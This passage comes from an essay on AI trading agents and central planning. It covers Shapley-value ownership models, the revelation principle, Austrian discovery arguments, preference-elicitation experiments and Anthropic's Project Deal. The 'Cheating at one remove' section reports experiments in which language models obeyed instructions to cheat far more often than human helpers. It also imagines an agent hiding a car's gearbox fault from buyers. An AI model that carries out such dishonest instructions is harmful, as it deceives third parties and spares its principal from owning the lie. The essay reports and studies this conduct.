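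λ > 1 + 3α.

The formula comes from dividing the proceeds by what economists call the Shapley value. Each party gets what it would add, on average, if the three arrived in a random order. In two of the six possible orders a given manager arrives last, and what she adds does not depend on who owns the cafés. In one order only headquarters has arrived before her. In the other three she arrives either first or after only the other manager, and in the model she counts as alone.

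Suppose an extra hour of her work yields $60 with headquarters and her own café, but $12 with the café alone, so α is 0.2. Apart from the part of her gain that ownership doesn't affect, she gets a sixth of $60 plus half of $12, or $16, under local ownership, and a sixth of $60λ, or $10λ, under central ownership. Central ownership therefore gives her more if λ is above 1.6, meaning that coordination raises the yield of her work by more than 60%. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés, so above 1.6 all three make more effort under central ownership. Below 1.6, central ownership can still produce more if headquarters' effort matters enough.

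Headquarters must also be able to process what it learns. In a chain of 100 similar cafés with the same α, the threshold for λ is about 4.8 if headquarters can handle only 25 cafés, but about 1.2 if it can handle all 100. AI therefore helps the centre both by making knowledge transferable and by increasing how much of it one decision-maker can use.

Companies were planning centrally before AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to decide when each shop should mix dough, which cookies it should bake and when it should hand out free samples. Walmart's head office decides what each store stocks. But both companies operate within a market, so they can see from prices what flour, labour and shop space are worth to others, which the planners in Mises's argument could not do.

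### What the model leaves out

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, managers can cooperate only through headquarters. This excludes the direct bargaining that AI agents could make possible, and changing the assumption changes the result. Suppose the two managers' agents could coordinate the cafés as well as headquarters can. A manager who joins when only the other manager is present would then add $60 times λ instead of $12. Local ownership would give her $14 plus $10 times λ, which is always more than the $10 times λ she gets under central ownership. Headquarters' own effort might still make central ownership better, but no value of λ would guarantee it.

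The model is also about firms. Its three parties choose an ownership arrangement together to maximize the total they can divide, whereas a planning authority would usually take ownership without asking everyone. Households don't produce output for a headquarters to increase, and they disagree about what the economy should achieve. The condition therefore applies better to whether a café chain should own its branches than to whether a state should allocate shoes.

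Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe conditions that favour decentralization even with very capable AI. Some knowledge may be hard to record, including unusual tastes and rare situations with little data. Local decisions are also better where signals from the centre would arrive too late, as with a Mars rover. Competition law may limit centralization, and people may want a human judge or pilot regardless of efficiency. Knowledge can also flow from headquarters to the branches. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy, but allow that local decisions may do better in turbulent periods.

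In his published comment, the economist Avi Goldfarb puts more weight on the outward flow of knowledge. Much of a franchise's tacit knowledge, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains, is held at headquarters, while the branches follow a manual. *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* argues that AI could give a restaurant owner the demand forecasts and stock planning that only a chain could once afford, so she might leave the chain. This depends on AI spreading widely, and Goldfarb notes that 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. He also has "quibbles" with the step from a model of firms to conclusions about socialism. If that step is valid, he adds, the opposite result would equally support a new era of entrepreneurial capitalism.

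### Using people's agents to plan

Trading agents could make a planner's work much easier. To trade well, an agent needs a description of what the person it trades for wants, detailed enough to tell whether she would pay $7 for a particular item. Hayek's planner had no such description, but with trading agents one would exist for every household, and a planner could query it. Gmeiner and Harper observe that many phones already learn their users' preferences and could supply them to a planning system in clean, processed form.

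A planner could announce trial prices, ask each agent what its household would buy, and adjust the prices until the requests matched the supply, without having to ask about every combination of goods. This is Lange's trial and error, but it could run overnight, and no household would pay a wrong price along the way.

If an agent's description of what a person wants is good enough for spending that person's money, it seems good enough for a planner to use. If it isn't, the person shouldn't give the agent an open mandate. People who favour agents and oppose planning need to answer this argument.

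One possible answer is that the agent can work with a much less complete description of a person's wants than a planner can. It needs to understand only the purchases it is about to make, and it can ask its principal when it is unsure. A planner deciding how many shoe factories to build needs to know what people will buy years from now, including products that don't exist yet. Some critics go further and argue that people form their wants only in the act of choosing, in which case neither the planner nor the agent could learn those wants beforehand. Households' agents also have no information about production costs. A planner would have to query firms, which have the motives to mislead it that Gmeiner and Harper describe.

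### Why one machine could match any bargain

The revelation principle, a result in economic theory, supports the planner. It holds that people could achieve any outcome they can reach by bargaining, bidding or bluffing if they instead told the truth to one central machine that follows the right rule. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and several economists, including Myerson, proved versions of it in the 1970s.

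In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays their own bid, a buyer who values a painting at $900 will bid less, perhaps $600, to keep some of the gain. If a machine bids for her, she can tell it that the painting is worth $900 to her, and it will enter the $600 bid she would have chosen. She has no reason to lie, because a lie would only make the machine enter a different bid, which she could have made herself if it were better for her. The same method works for any kind of haggling.

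A loyal agent is already such a machine for one person. The principle implies that a single machine acting for everybody could produce the same result. It also explains how Myerson and Satterthwaite could rule out every possible bargaining procedure, since they only had to examine those in which people report honestly.

The principle holds only if people know what they want and can report it at no cost. The machine must use the $900 only as the bidder would have used it, as promised, and its designer must know how people would have behaved. The machine must also reproduce the payments, not just the allocation. A planner who gives the painting to the same person but changes what she pays is running a different procedure, so the principle no longer shows that she will be honest.

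*Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) gives a familiar example of a central machine of this kind, an auctioneer who collects private valuations and picks the winner by a fixed rule. In one common form, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so people can safely bid what the item is worth to them.

### Three households and two charging slots

Three households want to charge their cars tonight, but there are only two charging slots. A slot is worth $9 to the Ahmeds, $6 to the Browns and $4 to the Costas. At a price of $5, the Ahmeds and the Browns get the slots, whether the households buy for themselves or their agents buy for them. A planner who maximizes total stated value would also choose these two, because their combined value of $15 is higher than any other pair's.

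Now suppose the Costas' profile is wrong. It still lists a slot as worth $4 to them, but they have an early drive tomorrow, so a slot is worth $8. The best total is now $17, from the Ahmeds and the Costas.

| | How the Costas can correct the mistake | What it would cost them to claim $8 if a slot were worth only $4 |
|---|---|---|
| People trade | They ignore the profile and bid for themselves | At least $6 for the slot |
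| Agents trade | They instruct the agent, or buy a slot from the Browns | At least $6 for the slot |
| A planner maximizes stated value and slots are free | They ask the planner to change the profile | Nothing |
| A planner maximizes stated value and winners pay the highest losing value | They ask the planner to change the profile | $6 for the slot |

When people trade, the mistake doesn't matter. The Costas want a slot at $5, so three households compete for two slots, and the price rises until the Browns drop out at $6.

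The mistake matters because the agent sees a price of $5 and does nothing. An approval mandate doesn't protect the Costas here, because it only lets them reject purchases the agent proposes, and the agent has decided not to buy. They may discover the problem only when they go to plug in the car. They can still offer the Browns $7, which leaves both households a dollar better off than before, and then correct the agent's instructions.

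A planner has to judge whether the Costas' new claim is true. If slots are free, the Browns can answer by claiming $10, and the planner learns nothing from either figure. Charging for the slots solves this. Under the rule in the table's last row, the Costas would pay $6, the value of the slot to the Browns. That is worth paying if the Costas value the slot at $8, but not if they value it at $4. A planner that charges this way can correct the error as well as a market can, if the Costas notice the error in time or the planner lets them trade afterwards.

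A planner might instead rank households by need. Suppose the Costas drive a child to dialysis, one of the Browns is a nurse on night shifts, and the Ahmeds are planning a day at the beach. The planner gives the slots to the Costas and the Browns. Their original stated values total only $10, but the Costas may have said $4 because they couldn't afford more. Correcting their figure to $8 wouldn't change this planner's decision. Its mistakes would be about facts, such as whether the dialysis has ended. If households could sell their slots, the Browns might sell theirs to the Ahmeds for $7, so the planner would also have to decide whether to forbid sales.

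Someone would have to write down what counts as need, and Gmeiner and Harper show how hard that is. A drug costing hundreds of thousands of dollars might give a dying patient two or three more months. A planner whose goal is to preserve life would provide it, while one who wants the most health for the money would treat patients with better prospects. More data about the patients wouldn't settle which goal is right.

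### Equal allocations, unequal arrangements

Even if a planner and a market would charge the same two cars, they differ in who gets paid and who can refuse. Suppose both slots are on the Costas' land and the original values are correct. If the Costas sell the slots for $5 each, they receive $10. If a planner assigns the slots to the Ahmeds and the Browns for free, the same cars get charged and the Costas receive nothing. In a market, the Costas could also refuse to sell, perhaps because the Browns blocked their drive last time, but under a planner they would need permission to keep a slot assigned to someone else.

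These differences affect what people report. If the planner takes slots from households that state a low value, the Costas have good reason to state a high one. Honest answers can also hurt people later. Soviet planners often raised the target of a factory that had exceeded it, so managers learned to hide how much they could produce. A household whose agent revealed that it would pay $8 might similarly face an $8 charge next year. The revelation principle rules this out by assuming that the machine keeps its promise, but Acemoglu's example of Stalin casts doubt on that assumption.

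A planner could also try to copy the market's arrangements by recording who owns each slot, paying the owners, accepting refusals and binding itself to a published rule. It would then be running a central clearing system, in which one computation matches all offers and requests, as already happens in some real markets. The households would share a computer, but they would also have private property and prices, which Mises said a planned economy lacks.

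## The case that choosing cannot be handed over

A planner and a trading agent both work from a description of what somebody wants. Two groups of critics think no description can replace choosing. Economists of the Austrian school, the tradition of Mises and Hayek, argue that choosing produces knowledge that nobody, not even the person choosing, had beforehand. Legal scholars, psychologists and AI researchers worry about what people lose when they stop choosing and who gains power over them as a result.

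The American economist Don Lavoie argued in a 1985 book that central planning concentrates economic power in one authority, and that this authority cannot obtain the knowledge it needs. The opening pages of the Mercatus Center's edition, *National Economic Planning*, summarize both complaints. Personal agents would leave power and knowledge more widely spread, so an opponent of planning need not object to them. But some of the arguments against planning apply to more than planning.

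### What competition finds out

Hayek's 1945 essay is about facts that a planner lacks but somebody already knows. *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), a translation of a 1968 lecture, adds facts that nobody knows yet. Hayek argues that competition between businesses, like a race or an examination, would be absurd if the organizers knew the result in advance. People find out which things count as goods, and how scarce they are, only by competing. Much of a person's knowledge is an ability to spot openings, which she could not describe to a government agency and can use only when she can see from prices what others need. A retired seamstress may not realize that she knows anything valuable until she sees what people pay to have old coats relined.

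Hayek conceded that discovery through competition has a serious drawback, since it works by disappointing people who guessed wrong. He also conceded that nobody can test the theory in the cases that matter, because an observer would already have to know everything there was to discover to measure how much of it competition had found. One can only compare societies that rely on competition with societies that don't, and Hayek thought history clearly favoured those that do. That comparison provides little evidence about trading agents, because no society has yet relied on them.

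Israel Kirzner, an economist who studied under Mises, attributed such discoveries to alertness, the human ability to notice opportunities one isn't looking for. He distinguished this from search, in which a person knows what is missing, such as a phone number, and can decide how long to look for it. Someone who notices a new, cheaper grocer while walking past didn't know there was anything to look for. Agents make search much easier, but it is less clear that they can be alert on a person's behalf.

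Lavoie put more weight on tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully put into words, as a cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how. According to Boettke and colleagues, he followed the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi in comparing the market to a community of scientists. Researchers pursue conflicting hunches and judge one another's work, and nobody could plan their discoveries because nobody knows what they will be. Econlib's *Don Lavoie on the Continuing Relevance of the Knowledge Problem* quotes his conclusion that comprehensive planning loses the knowledge produced when separate decision makers compete. If two bakers disagree about whether people on a street want rye bread, both can open and find out, but a planner who backs one of them never learns whether the other was right.

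### Would a planner who knew everything succeed?

Hayek accepted that a mind with complete information could pick any possible combination of goods and distribute it as it wished, but objected that no such mind exists. The American economist James Buchanan, in his 1982 note *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*, argued that even an all-knowing planner could not reproduce what a market does.

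Economists usually suppose that people have a complete ranking of everything they might want. A planner who knew all the rankings could then copy the market's result by decree. Buchanan replied that people with such rankings would only be following them, not choosing. He argued that people do make choices, and that the ranking an economist attributes to them afterwards is a product of those choices. People do not know what they will choose until they start to trade, he concluded, so a planner logically cannot know it either, unless people have no free will.

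The last step is weak, because someone else may be able to predict a choice before the chooser knows it. A man may know what his wife will order before she has opened the menu, and she still chooses freely. Buchanan needs the stronger claim that nothing about her determines the choice beforehand, and economics cannot establish that. But he also had an objection that doesn't depend on prediction, which was to treating the market as a means to an efficient result that economists define separately from the trading. If what matters is that people make the exchanges themselves, reaching the same result without their doing so would not be enough. This objection is more about freedom than knowledge, and it would apply to a perfect agent as well as to a perfect planner.

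*On the feasibility of technosocialism* (Boettke and Candela, 2023) applies the discovery argument to AI. Technosocialism is the hope, taken from Brett King and Richard Petty's book *The Rise of Technosocialism*, that AI will automate society and produce abundance for everyone. Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, holds a similar view, predicting that with enough data "we may be able to find the invisible hand of the market" and plan accordingly (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible*, 2023).

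Boettke and Candela regard this as a restatement of Lange's proposal. It treats the economy as a calculation on existing data, but according to the abstract in P2P Foundation's *Computer Advances Cannot Replace the Market-Based Discovery Process*, the knowledge that matters "only emerges through the exchange of property rights". A planner can solve the calculation by assuming complete knowledge and an unchanging economy, but nothing would be left to invent in such an economy.

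Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, argue that computing power does make a difference, and point out that proposals for planning have developed along with the technology. Boettke and Candela are right that processing old data faster is not the same as trying something new, but owners aren't the only ones who can try things. A planning authority could give a new oven to a thousand kitchens and see who keeps using it. The difficulty would be deciding whose ideas to test, because an inventor the authority turns down has no other investor to go to.

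### Can software be an entrepreneur?

Martinelli, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, tries to show in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* that no future AI could remove this difficulty. Martinelli sorts everything that acts by how much it decides for itself. At the lowest level is a speed camera, which issues a fine whenever a car passes too fast. A chess program decides more, because it finds its own way to a goal that others have set. Only people set themselves entirely new goals, as when an office worker abruptly leaves for a walk by a lake.

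Entrepreneurs work at this highest level, which Martinelli calls proactive. When someone decides to import copper, shipping traffic in the Suez Canal becomes relevant to her, and no planner could have listed it as relevant beforehand. An AI system takes its goals from its developers, its training data or its users, and a government takes them from its members. Martinelli argues that without entrepreneurs, nobody is left to give an economy a new direction.

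Martinelli's argument does not fully support his conclusion. By his own account, entrepreneurs set these new goals to serve their existing goal of making a profit. A chess program also generates intermediate goals, such as trapping a bishop. A program instructed to make money might select importing copper as an intermediate goal, and monitoring the canal would then be as useful to it as to any other importer. Martinelli rules out more capable software by assuming that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in all areas, is impossible in principle. Many AI researchers would reject that assumption.

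He is also inconsistent about ordinary shoppers. He places buying and selling at the lowest level, with the speed camera. If so, software could do everyone's shopping without any loss of discovery, as long as people still founded the businesses. Yet he also endorses Mises's remark that every actor in a living economy is an entrepreneur, citing a customer who tries a new supermarket to save a couple of dollars on cheese. That customer is doing a little of what Kirzner called discovery, which would be lost if an agent always reordered from the old supermarket.

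*Context Engineering*, an essay by cpwalker, who works in legal AI, offers some evidence on whether software can notice the unexpected. The writer used a language model to analyse hundreds of conversations between a company's sales staff and potential customers. Many people in one part of the market described the same unmet need in almost the same words, while the company's advertising stressed something else. Nobody on the team had noticed this, because no single call revealed the pattern. The company changed its product plans as a result.

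The writer helped the software achieve this apparent alertness by filtering the transcripts and telling the model what mattered to the company. The essay also warns against letting a model learn from everything. A start-up may accept risky contracts for three years because it urgently needs customers, and a model that learns from those contracts will treat the risky terms as normal. Only someone who was there knows which decisions were expedient. A trading agent has the same problem when it learns from the orders of someone who bought the cheapest food throughout her student years. The essay is one practitioner's account, and the writer's trade benefits if the work stays difficult, but the contract example is convincing by itself.

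### A desk by the window

Nadia wants a desk for her bedroom. She decides it should be at least 140 centimetres wide and cost no more than $400. In the second shop, she sits at one that meets both requirements, and after ten minutes notices that she has mostly been looking out of the window. At home, a desk that wide would fit only against a wall where she would face away from the window. She instead buys a $150 folding table that fits under the windowsill, though that morning she would have rejected it as too narrow.

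An agent with a bounded mandate would have followed her instructions perfectly and bought her a good wide desk for $360. She might never have learned that she preferred the table.

A better agent could help Nadia make the discovery by asking for a photograph of the room and showing her how several very different pieces would look there, including one that breaks her rule about width. She would still notice for herself what she wanted. An agent with an open mandate could instead make the discovery for her. If she takes her laptop to the kitchen window every morning, it might infer that she wants daylight and order the folding table without asking.

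Whether she would lose anything by that depends on where her preference came from. If she has always worked better in daylight without realizing it, an agent may discover this sooner than she does. If the visit to the shop created her preference for the table, an agent would not have been mistaken to buy the desk, because she had no preference yet for it to overlook. She might have grown just as fond of the desk, but she would have lost the chance to decide for herself. So the more radical version of the discovery argument, that wants do not exist before people choose, makes it harder to accuse agents of getting those wants wrong, and works better as an argument about what choosing means to people.

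Furniture makers also learn from Nadia's purchase that somebody wants a narrow table near a window. If agents buy whatever people first ask for, makers get less of this information, and anyone selling a new kind of table has to get past agents that screen out everything their principals haven't mentioned. Agents could correct for this by deliberately trying unfamiliar things. If a million households buy coffee every week and their agents choose an unknown brand one time in twenty, new roasters get 50,000 trials a week, possibly more than shoppers with fixed habits give them now. The households would have to put up with some bad coffee and tell their agents which coffee was bad.

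The need for discovery is therefore a stronger objection to a planner than to agents. Under a planner, the maker of the folding table needs permission to produce it. When agents trade, the maker needs only a few buyers, and Nadia can still go to the shops herself.

People have also long handed choices over to brokers, wine merchants and interior decorators, and markets went on discovering things. Much of what people buy, such as another packet of their usual washing powder, teaches them nothing anyway. But this reply has a limit, as index funds show. These funds buy shares in every large company in proportion to its size, so their owners do nothing to help work out what any company is worth and rely on other investors to do it. An economy could similarly let agents handle most purchases if enough people kept looking for themselves, but nobody knows how many would be enough.

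Nobody has to settle that number in advance, either. According to Boettke and colleagues, the economists Piano and Rouanet start from Coase's explanation of firms and argue that only competition between firms of different sizes shows how much work is better organized by orders than by contracts. The same reasoning applies to delegating to agents. Some people will let agents buy their groceries but choose their own furniture, others will delegate both, and each can see how the others fare and change course. A planner who took over everyone's choices at once would remove that comparison.

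### What choosing does for the chooser

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people exercise their judgment only when they choose, and that judgment, like a muscle, improves only with use. The legal scholars Michal Gal and Niva Elkin-Koren raised a related worry in *Algorithmic Consumers* (2017), an early study of programs that decide what to buy and then buy it. They describe many benefits of such programs, which can, for example, resist sales tricks that exploit human weaknesses. But the programs also distance consumers from the decision, and Gal and Elkin-Koren consider the loss of autonomy a drawback even if the purchase is a good one.

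A defender of agents can answer that deciding to use one is itself an autonomous choice, like hiring an accountant. This argument is stronger when a person reviews the agent's mandate every month than when she gave it years ago and has forgotten it.

Quentin André and colleagues argue in *Consumer Choice and Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2018) that people want to feel their choices are their own, so technology that makes choosing easier can also leave them less content. Earlier experiments by Simona Botti and Sheena Iyengar (2004) suggest that whether people are happier choosing for themselves depends on how appealing the options are. In one, people tasted yoghurt in a flavour they had either chosen or been given. The choosers enjoyed it more than the others when the flavours were appealing, such as cinnamon and cocoa, but less when they were unappealing, such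 as celery seed and tarragon.

Buying a gift for a close friend is probably more like choosing between appealing flavours such as cinnamon and cocoa, and renewing car insurance more like choosing between unappealing ones such as celery seed and tarragon. If so, agents would help most with purchases people already resent. The comparison is loose, because the people in the experiment who could not choose their flavour also could not choose who picked it for them, whereas someone using an agent can select it and give it instructions.

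The usual reply to Mill is that people who save attention on insurance can use it for choices that matter more to them. Ashley Whillans and colleagues tested something close to this in *Buying time promotes happiness* (2017). They gave 60 working adults in Vancouver $40 on each of two weekends, to spend on an object one weekend and on something that saved time the other. People reported being happier after saving time. This supports handing over chores, but it doesn't show that people use the time they save to make better decisions.

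### Cheating at one remove

Handing over a choice can also make it easier for people to do something they would be ashamed to do themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, by Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), reports 13 experiments on this with more than 8,000 people. In the basic task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others had a program do it, which they instructed by writing a rule for each number, choosing the examples it would learn from, or setting a dial between accuracy and profit.

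About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules and only 12% to 16% of those who set the dial. The share among those who chose the examples was in between. This is probably because a rule like "when you see a two, report a six" is plainly an instruction to lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can avoid thinking about how the program will make that profit.

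In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. They didn't consistently ask for more cheating when the helper was a machine, but the language models were more likely to obey. They carried out instructions to cheat as much as possible roughly 60% to 95% of the time, compared with roughly 25% to 40% for human helpers, even though the humans would have earned money by obeying. Explicitly banning cheating in that particular task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't end it.

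This weakens the comparison with brokers. Suppose a woman selling a car with a failing gearbox tells a broker to get the highest price he can. The broker may refuse to hide the fault, out of conscience or fear for his reputation. An AI agent given the same instruction may leave the fault out of the advertisement without the owner ever deciding to deceive anyone. One remedy is for the agent to ask her whether to mention the fault, so that she has to explicitly order it to lie or tell the truth.

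The experiments are limited as evidence about trade because a die roll involves no buyer who might inspect the car, complain or refuse to deal with the seller again. The results also don't favour a planner over a market. A household that tells its agent to get it a charging slot has in effect set the dial to profit, whether the agent bargains with the neighbours or reports the household's needs to an authority.

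### An economy that can do without people

The most far-reaching objection is that people could lose their power over institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researchers Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers, who can strike, and customers, who can go elsewhere. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles one at a time, each time because it makes sense locally, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. This can happen without any AI system rebelling. Losing influence in one area also weakens it in others, because those who gain economic power can use it to shape laws and public opinion.

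This argument applies to trading agents because shopping is one of the ways people steer an economy. Defenders of these agents can reply that an agent spends the money of the person it represents, so sellers still have to satisfy that person. The reply is correct as far as it goes. If a household earns $50,000 a year and its agent spends the money faithfully, companies will compete for that income as they do now.

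The reply doesn't help if the household stops earning. Suppose AI takes its members' jobs and they live on $20,000 a year from the government. Companies will compete for the $20,000, but the household now depends on whoever sets the payment. It can no longer threaten to stop working, and even a perfect agent could not restore that threat. Most of the power that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose would therefore disappear with their jobs, whether or not they did their own shopping. Under a planner, the household would be weaker still, because it would also lose its influence as a customer and have only its vote. This is a forecast based on reasoning about how institutions behave, and nobody has yet measured such a decline.

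Delegated shopping could still add to the loss. A customer who reads that a clothing company mistreats its workers may stop buying from it, but her agent will keep buying unless it knows that she would mind. Agents could also make a boycott much easier, since one instruction would cover every future purchase. But she has to give the instruction, and someone who hasn't looked at her purchases for years may not know that she buys from that company.

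## How faithfully and how equally agents represent people

A loyal agent may keep buying from a company its principal would boycott because it does not know that she would mind. Closing such gaps requires what economists call preference elicitation, or finding out what a person wants well enough to act on it. The economics blog Knowledge Problem argues that once people delegate their trading, the bottleneck becomes preference elicitation rather than carrying out the transactions.

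An agent can learn what a person wants by interviewing her, reading a description she writes, studying her past choices, or taking correction after a mistake. Interviews can be quite formal. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes a method from behavioural economics in which the agent would list choices between a safer bet and a riskier one. The riskier bet gets better with each line, and the line at which the person switches to the riskier bet measures how much she would give up for certainty.

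An agent can fail to represent a person because she can't say what she wants or because it misreads what she says. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. It hadn't occurred to her to rule out long layovers. If she had written "no long layovers" and the agent had considered eleven hours short, the agent would have been at fault. A model that reads more carefully would prevent that mistake, but it wouldn't help when she leaves an instruction out.

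### Telling an agent and showing it

Ellis and Huang tested whether an agent learns more from a person's words or from her past choices. In their experiment, 267 American adults chose one gamble from each of 13 pairs and wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They then chose from 13 new pairs themselves. Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 predicted these new choices, one using only the earlier choices and the other only the instructions. The first was right 74% of the time and the second 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. Two past choices were as useful to an agent as the written instructions.

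Better instructions would have closed the gap, since the agent did about as well with instructions written by an AI system as it did with the participants' choices. People whose preferences break a standard rule of decision theory lost the most by relying on their own instructions. For example, someone may prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $45, yet prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30, even though the second pair offers the same prizes with each probability cut to a quarter. It is hard to write a simple instruction about risk that covers both choices, but an agent that has seen both can copy them.

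The participants also had to pick one of the two agents to choose for them, and they picked the more accurate one no more often than chance. So letting people decide how to instruct their agents doesn't ensure that they decide well. Ellis and Huang got similar results with another company's model, GPT-5.4.

The new gambles closely resembled the old ones, which favours learning from choices. A couple expecting their first child has never bought a cot, so an agent would learn little from their past orders about which one they want. A perfect score was probably impossible, because people often choose differently when they are offered the same gamble twice.

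### A paragraph in place of a ranking

The matching procedures that Shahidi and colleagues hope agents will make practical require a complete ranking from everyone. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) tested whether a short written description could replace that ranking. They asked 781 people who do paid online studies to explain, as if to a friend picking tasks for them, what they liked and what to avoid. One wanted tasks that worked on a phone, and another wanted nothing about animals after a task had shown upsetting material without warning.

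The participants then ranked 50 tasks, and most sorted only the top of the list. Putting 50 shuffled items in order takes about 39 moves, but the final lists were on average only 19 moves from the random order people first saw.

A language model turned each description into numbers. For every task, it estimated the probability p at which the writer would be indifferent between getting that task for certain and taking a gamble that gave her favourite task with probability p and her least favourite otherwise. A task she likes almost as much as her favourite gets a p close to 1.

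The half-sorted rankings were a poor test of the model's numbers, so the researchers invited people back two days later, and 704 came. Each person chose among up to three tasks without knowing which method had picked which task. One method let people take turns in random order, using their own rankings. Another used the model's numbers and gave everyone an equal artificial budget to spend on chances of getting each task. The third let everyone apply for a single task and drew lots when several people wanted the same one. People tended to prefer the task they got through the single application when tastes rarely overlapped, but their choices shifted towards tasks from the other two methods when many people wanted the same ones.

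This suggests that a paragraph can work as a substitute for a ranking, but not that it is better. The method that used the model's numbers also used a different rule for dividing up the tasks, so the rule may explain part of the result. The researchers also took each person's favourite from that person's own ranking, so the model didn't have to guess it. Horton co-founded a company that uses AI models for research, and Manning has a financial interest in it.

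A newer experiment by the same three researchers varies the list from 10 to 100 options. According to Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, as the list grows, people stop putting more effort into ranking and their choices become unstable, while a model can apply a written description to one more option with almost no extra work. The essay also reports a simulated market for contractors, where most of the gain came from having a model read the customers' free text. Its writers had expected an agent's follow-up questions to make the biggest difference. The questions may have helped less because each simulated customer's wants were a fixed set of six numbers, so a conversation couldn't help her discover what she wanted.

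An agent's questions should matter more when people have too many preferences to write down. In some auctions, people bid on combinations of items, and ten items make 1,023 possible combinations. For such auctions, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) designed language-model proxies that question bidders in ordinary language, so bidders don't have to price every combination.

### Two meetings or ten thousand profiles

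Liang's *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that wider search makes up for imperfect descriptions. In the model, a person with k traits is a point in k-dimensional space, and her best match is whoever is closest. She can either meet a few people at random and judge each one correctly, or let a platform compare AI profiles of a huge number of people, where every profile, including hers, has a random error on each trait.

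Suppose people are compared on one trait, and the others lie anywhere up to 1 unit from her on either side. If she meets m people, the closest is on average 1/(m + 1) away. If the typical profile error is 0.05, a platform with unlimited candidates can find a profile that matches hers exactly, but the person behind it is on average about 0.056 away, because errors can make two different people's profiles match. If she meets 17 people herself, the closest is on average 1/18 away, which is slightly nearer.

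Adding more profiles can't remove that error, so for any number of traits, some finite number of meetings beats the platform. Liang proves that two meetings are enough when there are enough traits. In her simulation of a platform with 10,000 profiles, two meetings were enough once there were about 150 traits. With that many traits, almost everyone is about equally far from the person searching, and the profile that looks closest usually does so because of chance errors.

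The two meetings win by very little. A random stranger is on average k/(k + 1) away, and the better of two strangers is

2k² / ((k + 1)(2k + 1))

away. At 150 traits these come to 0.993 and 0.990, where 1 is the farthest anyone can be. Even if she could meet all 10,000 people and judge each one perfectly, the closest would be about 0.94 away. In such a world nobody finds a close match by any method.

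The theorem also depends on how the model handles extra traits. As Liang adds traits, she keeps the profile error on each one the same. But everyone must still be within 1 unit of the person searching, so people's real differences on any single trait shrink. At 150 traits, the simulation's error on each trait is nearly three times the typical real difference. If the errors also shrank, and were small enough to begin with, a large enough platform could win again, although it might need more candidates than there are people. Liang notes that better profiles help without limit, whereas larger platforms do not.

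Liang's result assumes that many traits matter and that none can be predicted from the others. The tasks in Rusak and colleagues' experiment differed mainly in pay, length and kind of work, which may be why a paragraph was enough. Buying sneakers is probably more like choosing among those tasks, while choosing a flatmate is probably closer to Liang's model. Choosing a house, which Liang uses as an example, is somewhere in between. An agent could draw up a shortlist and let its principal visit the houses, but Liang conjectures that with very many traits the shortlist would hardly be better than a random one.

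She also shows how accurate profiles could give people an advantage. Suppose the platform has more data on some people and so describes them more accurately. When one of them searches, the platform will match her with another person it describes accurately more than half the time, even though the people it knows less about would suit her equally well. As the number of traits grows, that share approaches 100%, because errors scatter the less accurate profiles and they rarely land close to hers. A private person could miss a job or a flat that suited her because the platform had too little data to recognize the match.

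### A market in a San Francisco office

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) put agents on both sides of real trades. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Its model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office's messaging system. The agents couldn't consult the employees they represented, and no human could intervene.

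Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person.

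One person's agent got him the exact snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly but didn't know he already had the board. It would have caught the mistake by asking him one question before the deal, and under an approval mandate he could have refused the trade.

The mixed markets show what a better model was worth. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

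| What Anthropic measured | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | 0.378 |
| People who had both and ranked that run's results higher | 17 of 28 | 0.345 |

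The median item sold for $12, so the price gaps come to about a fifth of a typical price. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Anthropic acknowledges that this is in some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that how people write their instructions affects how well their agents perform.

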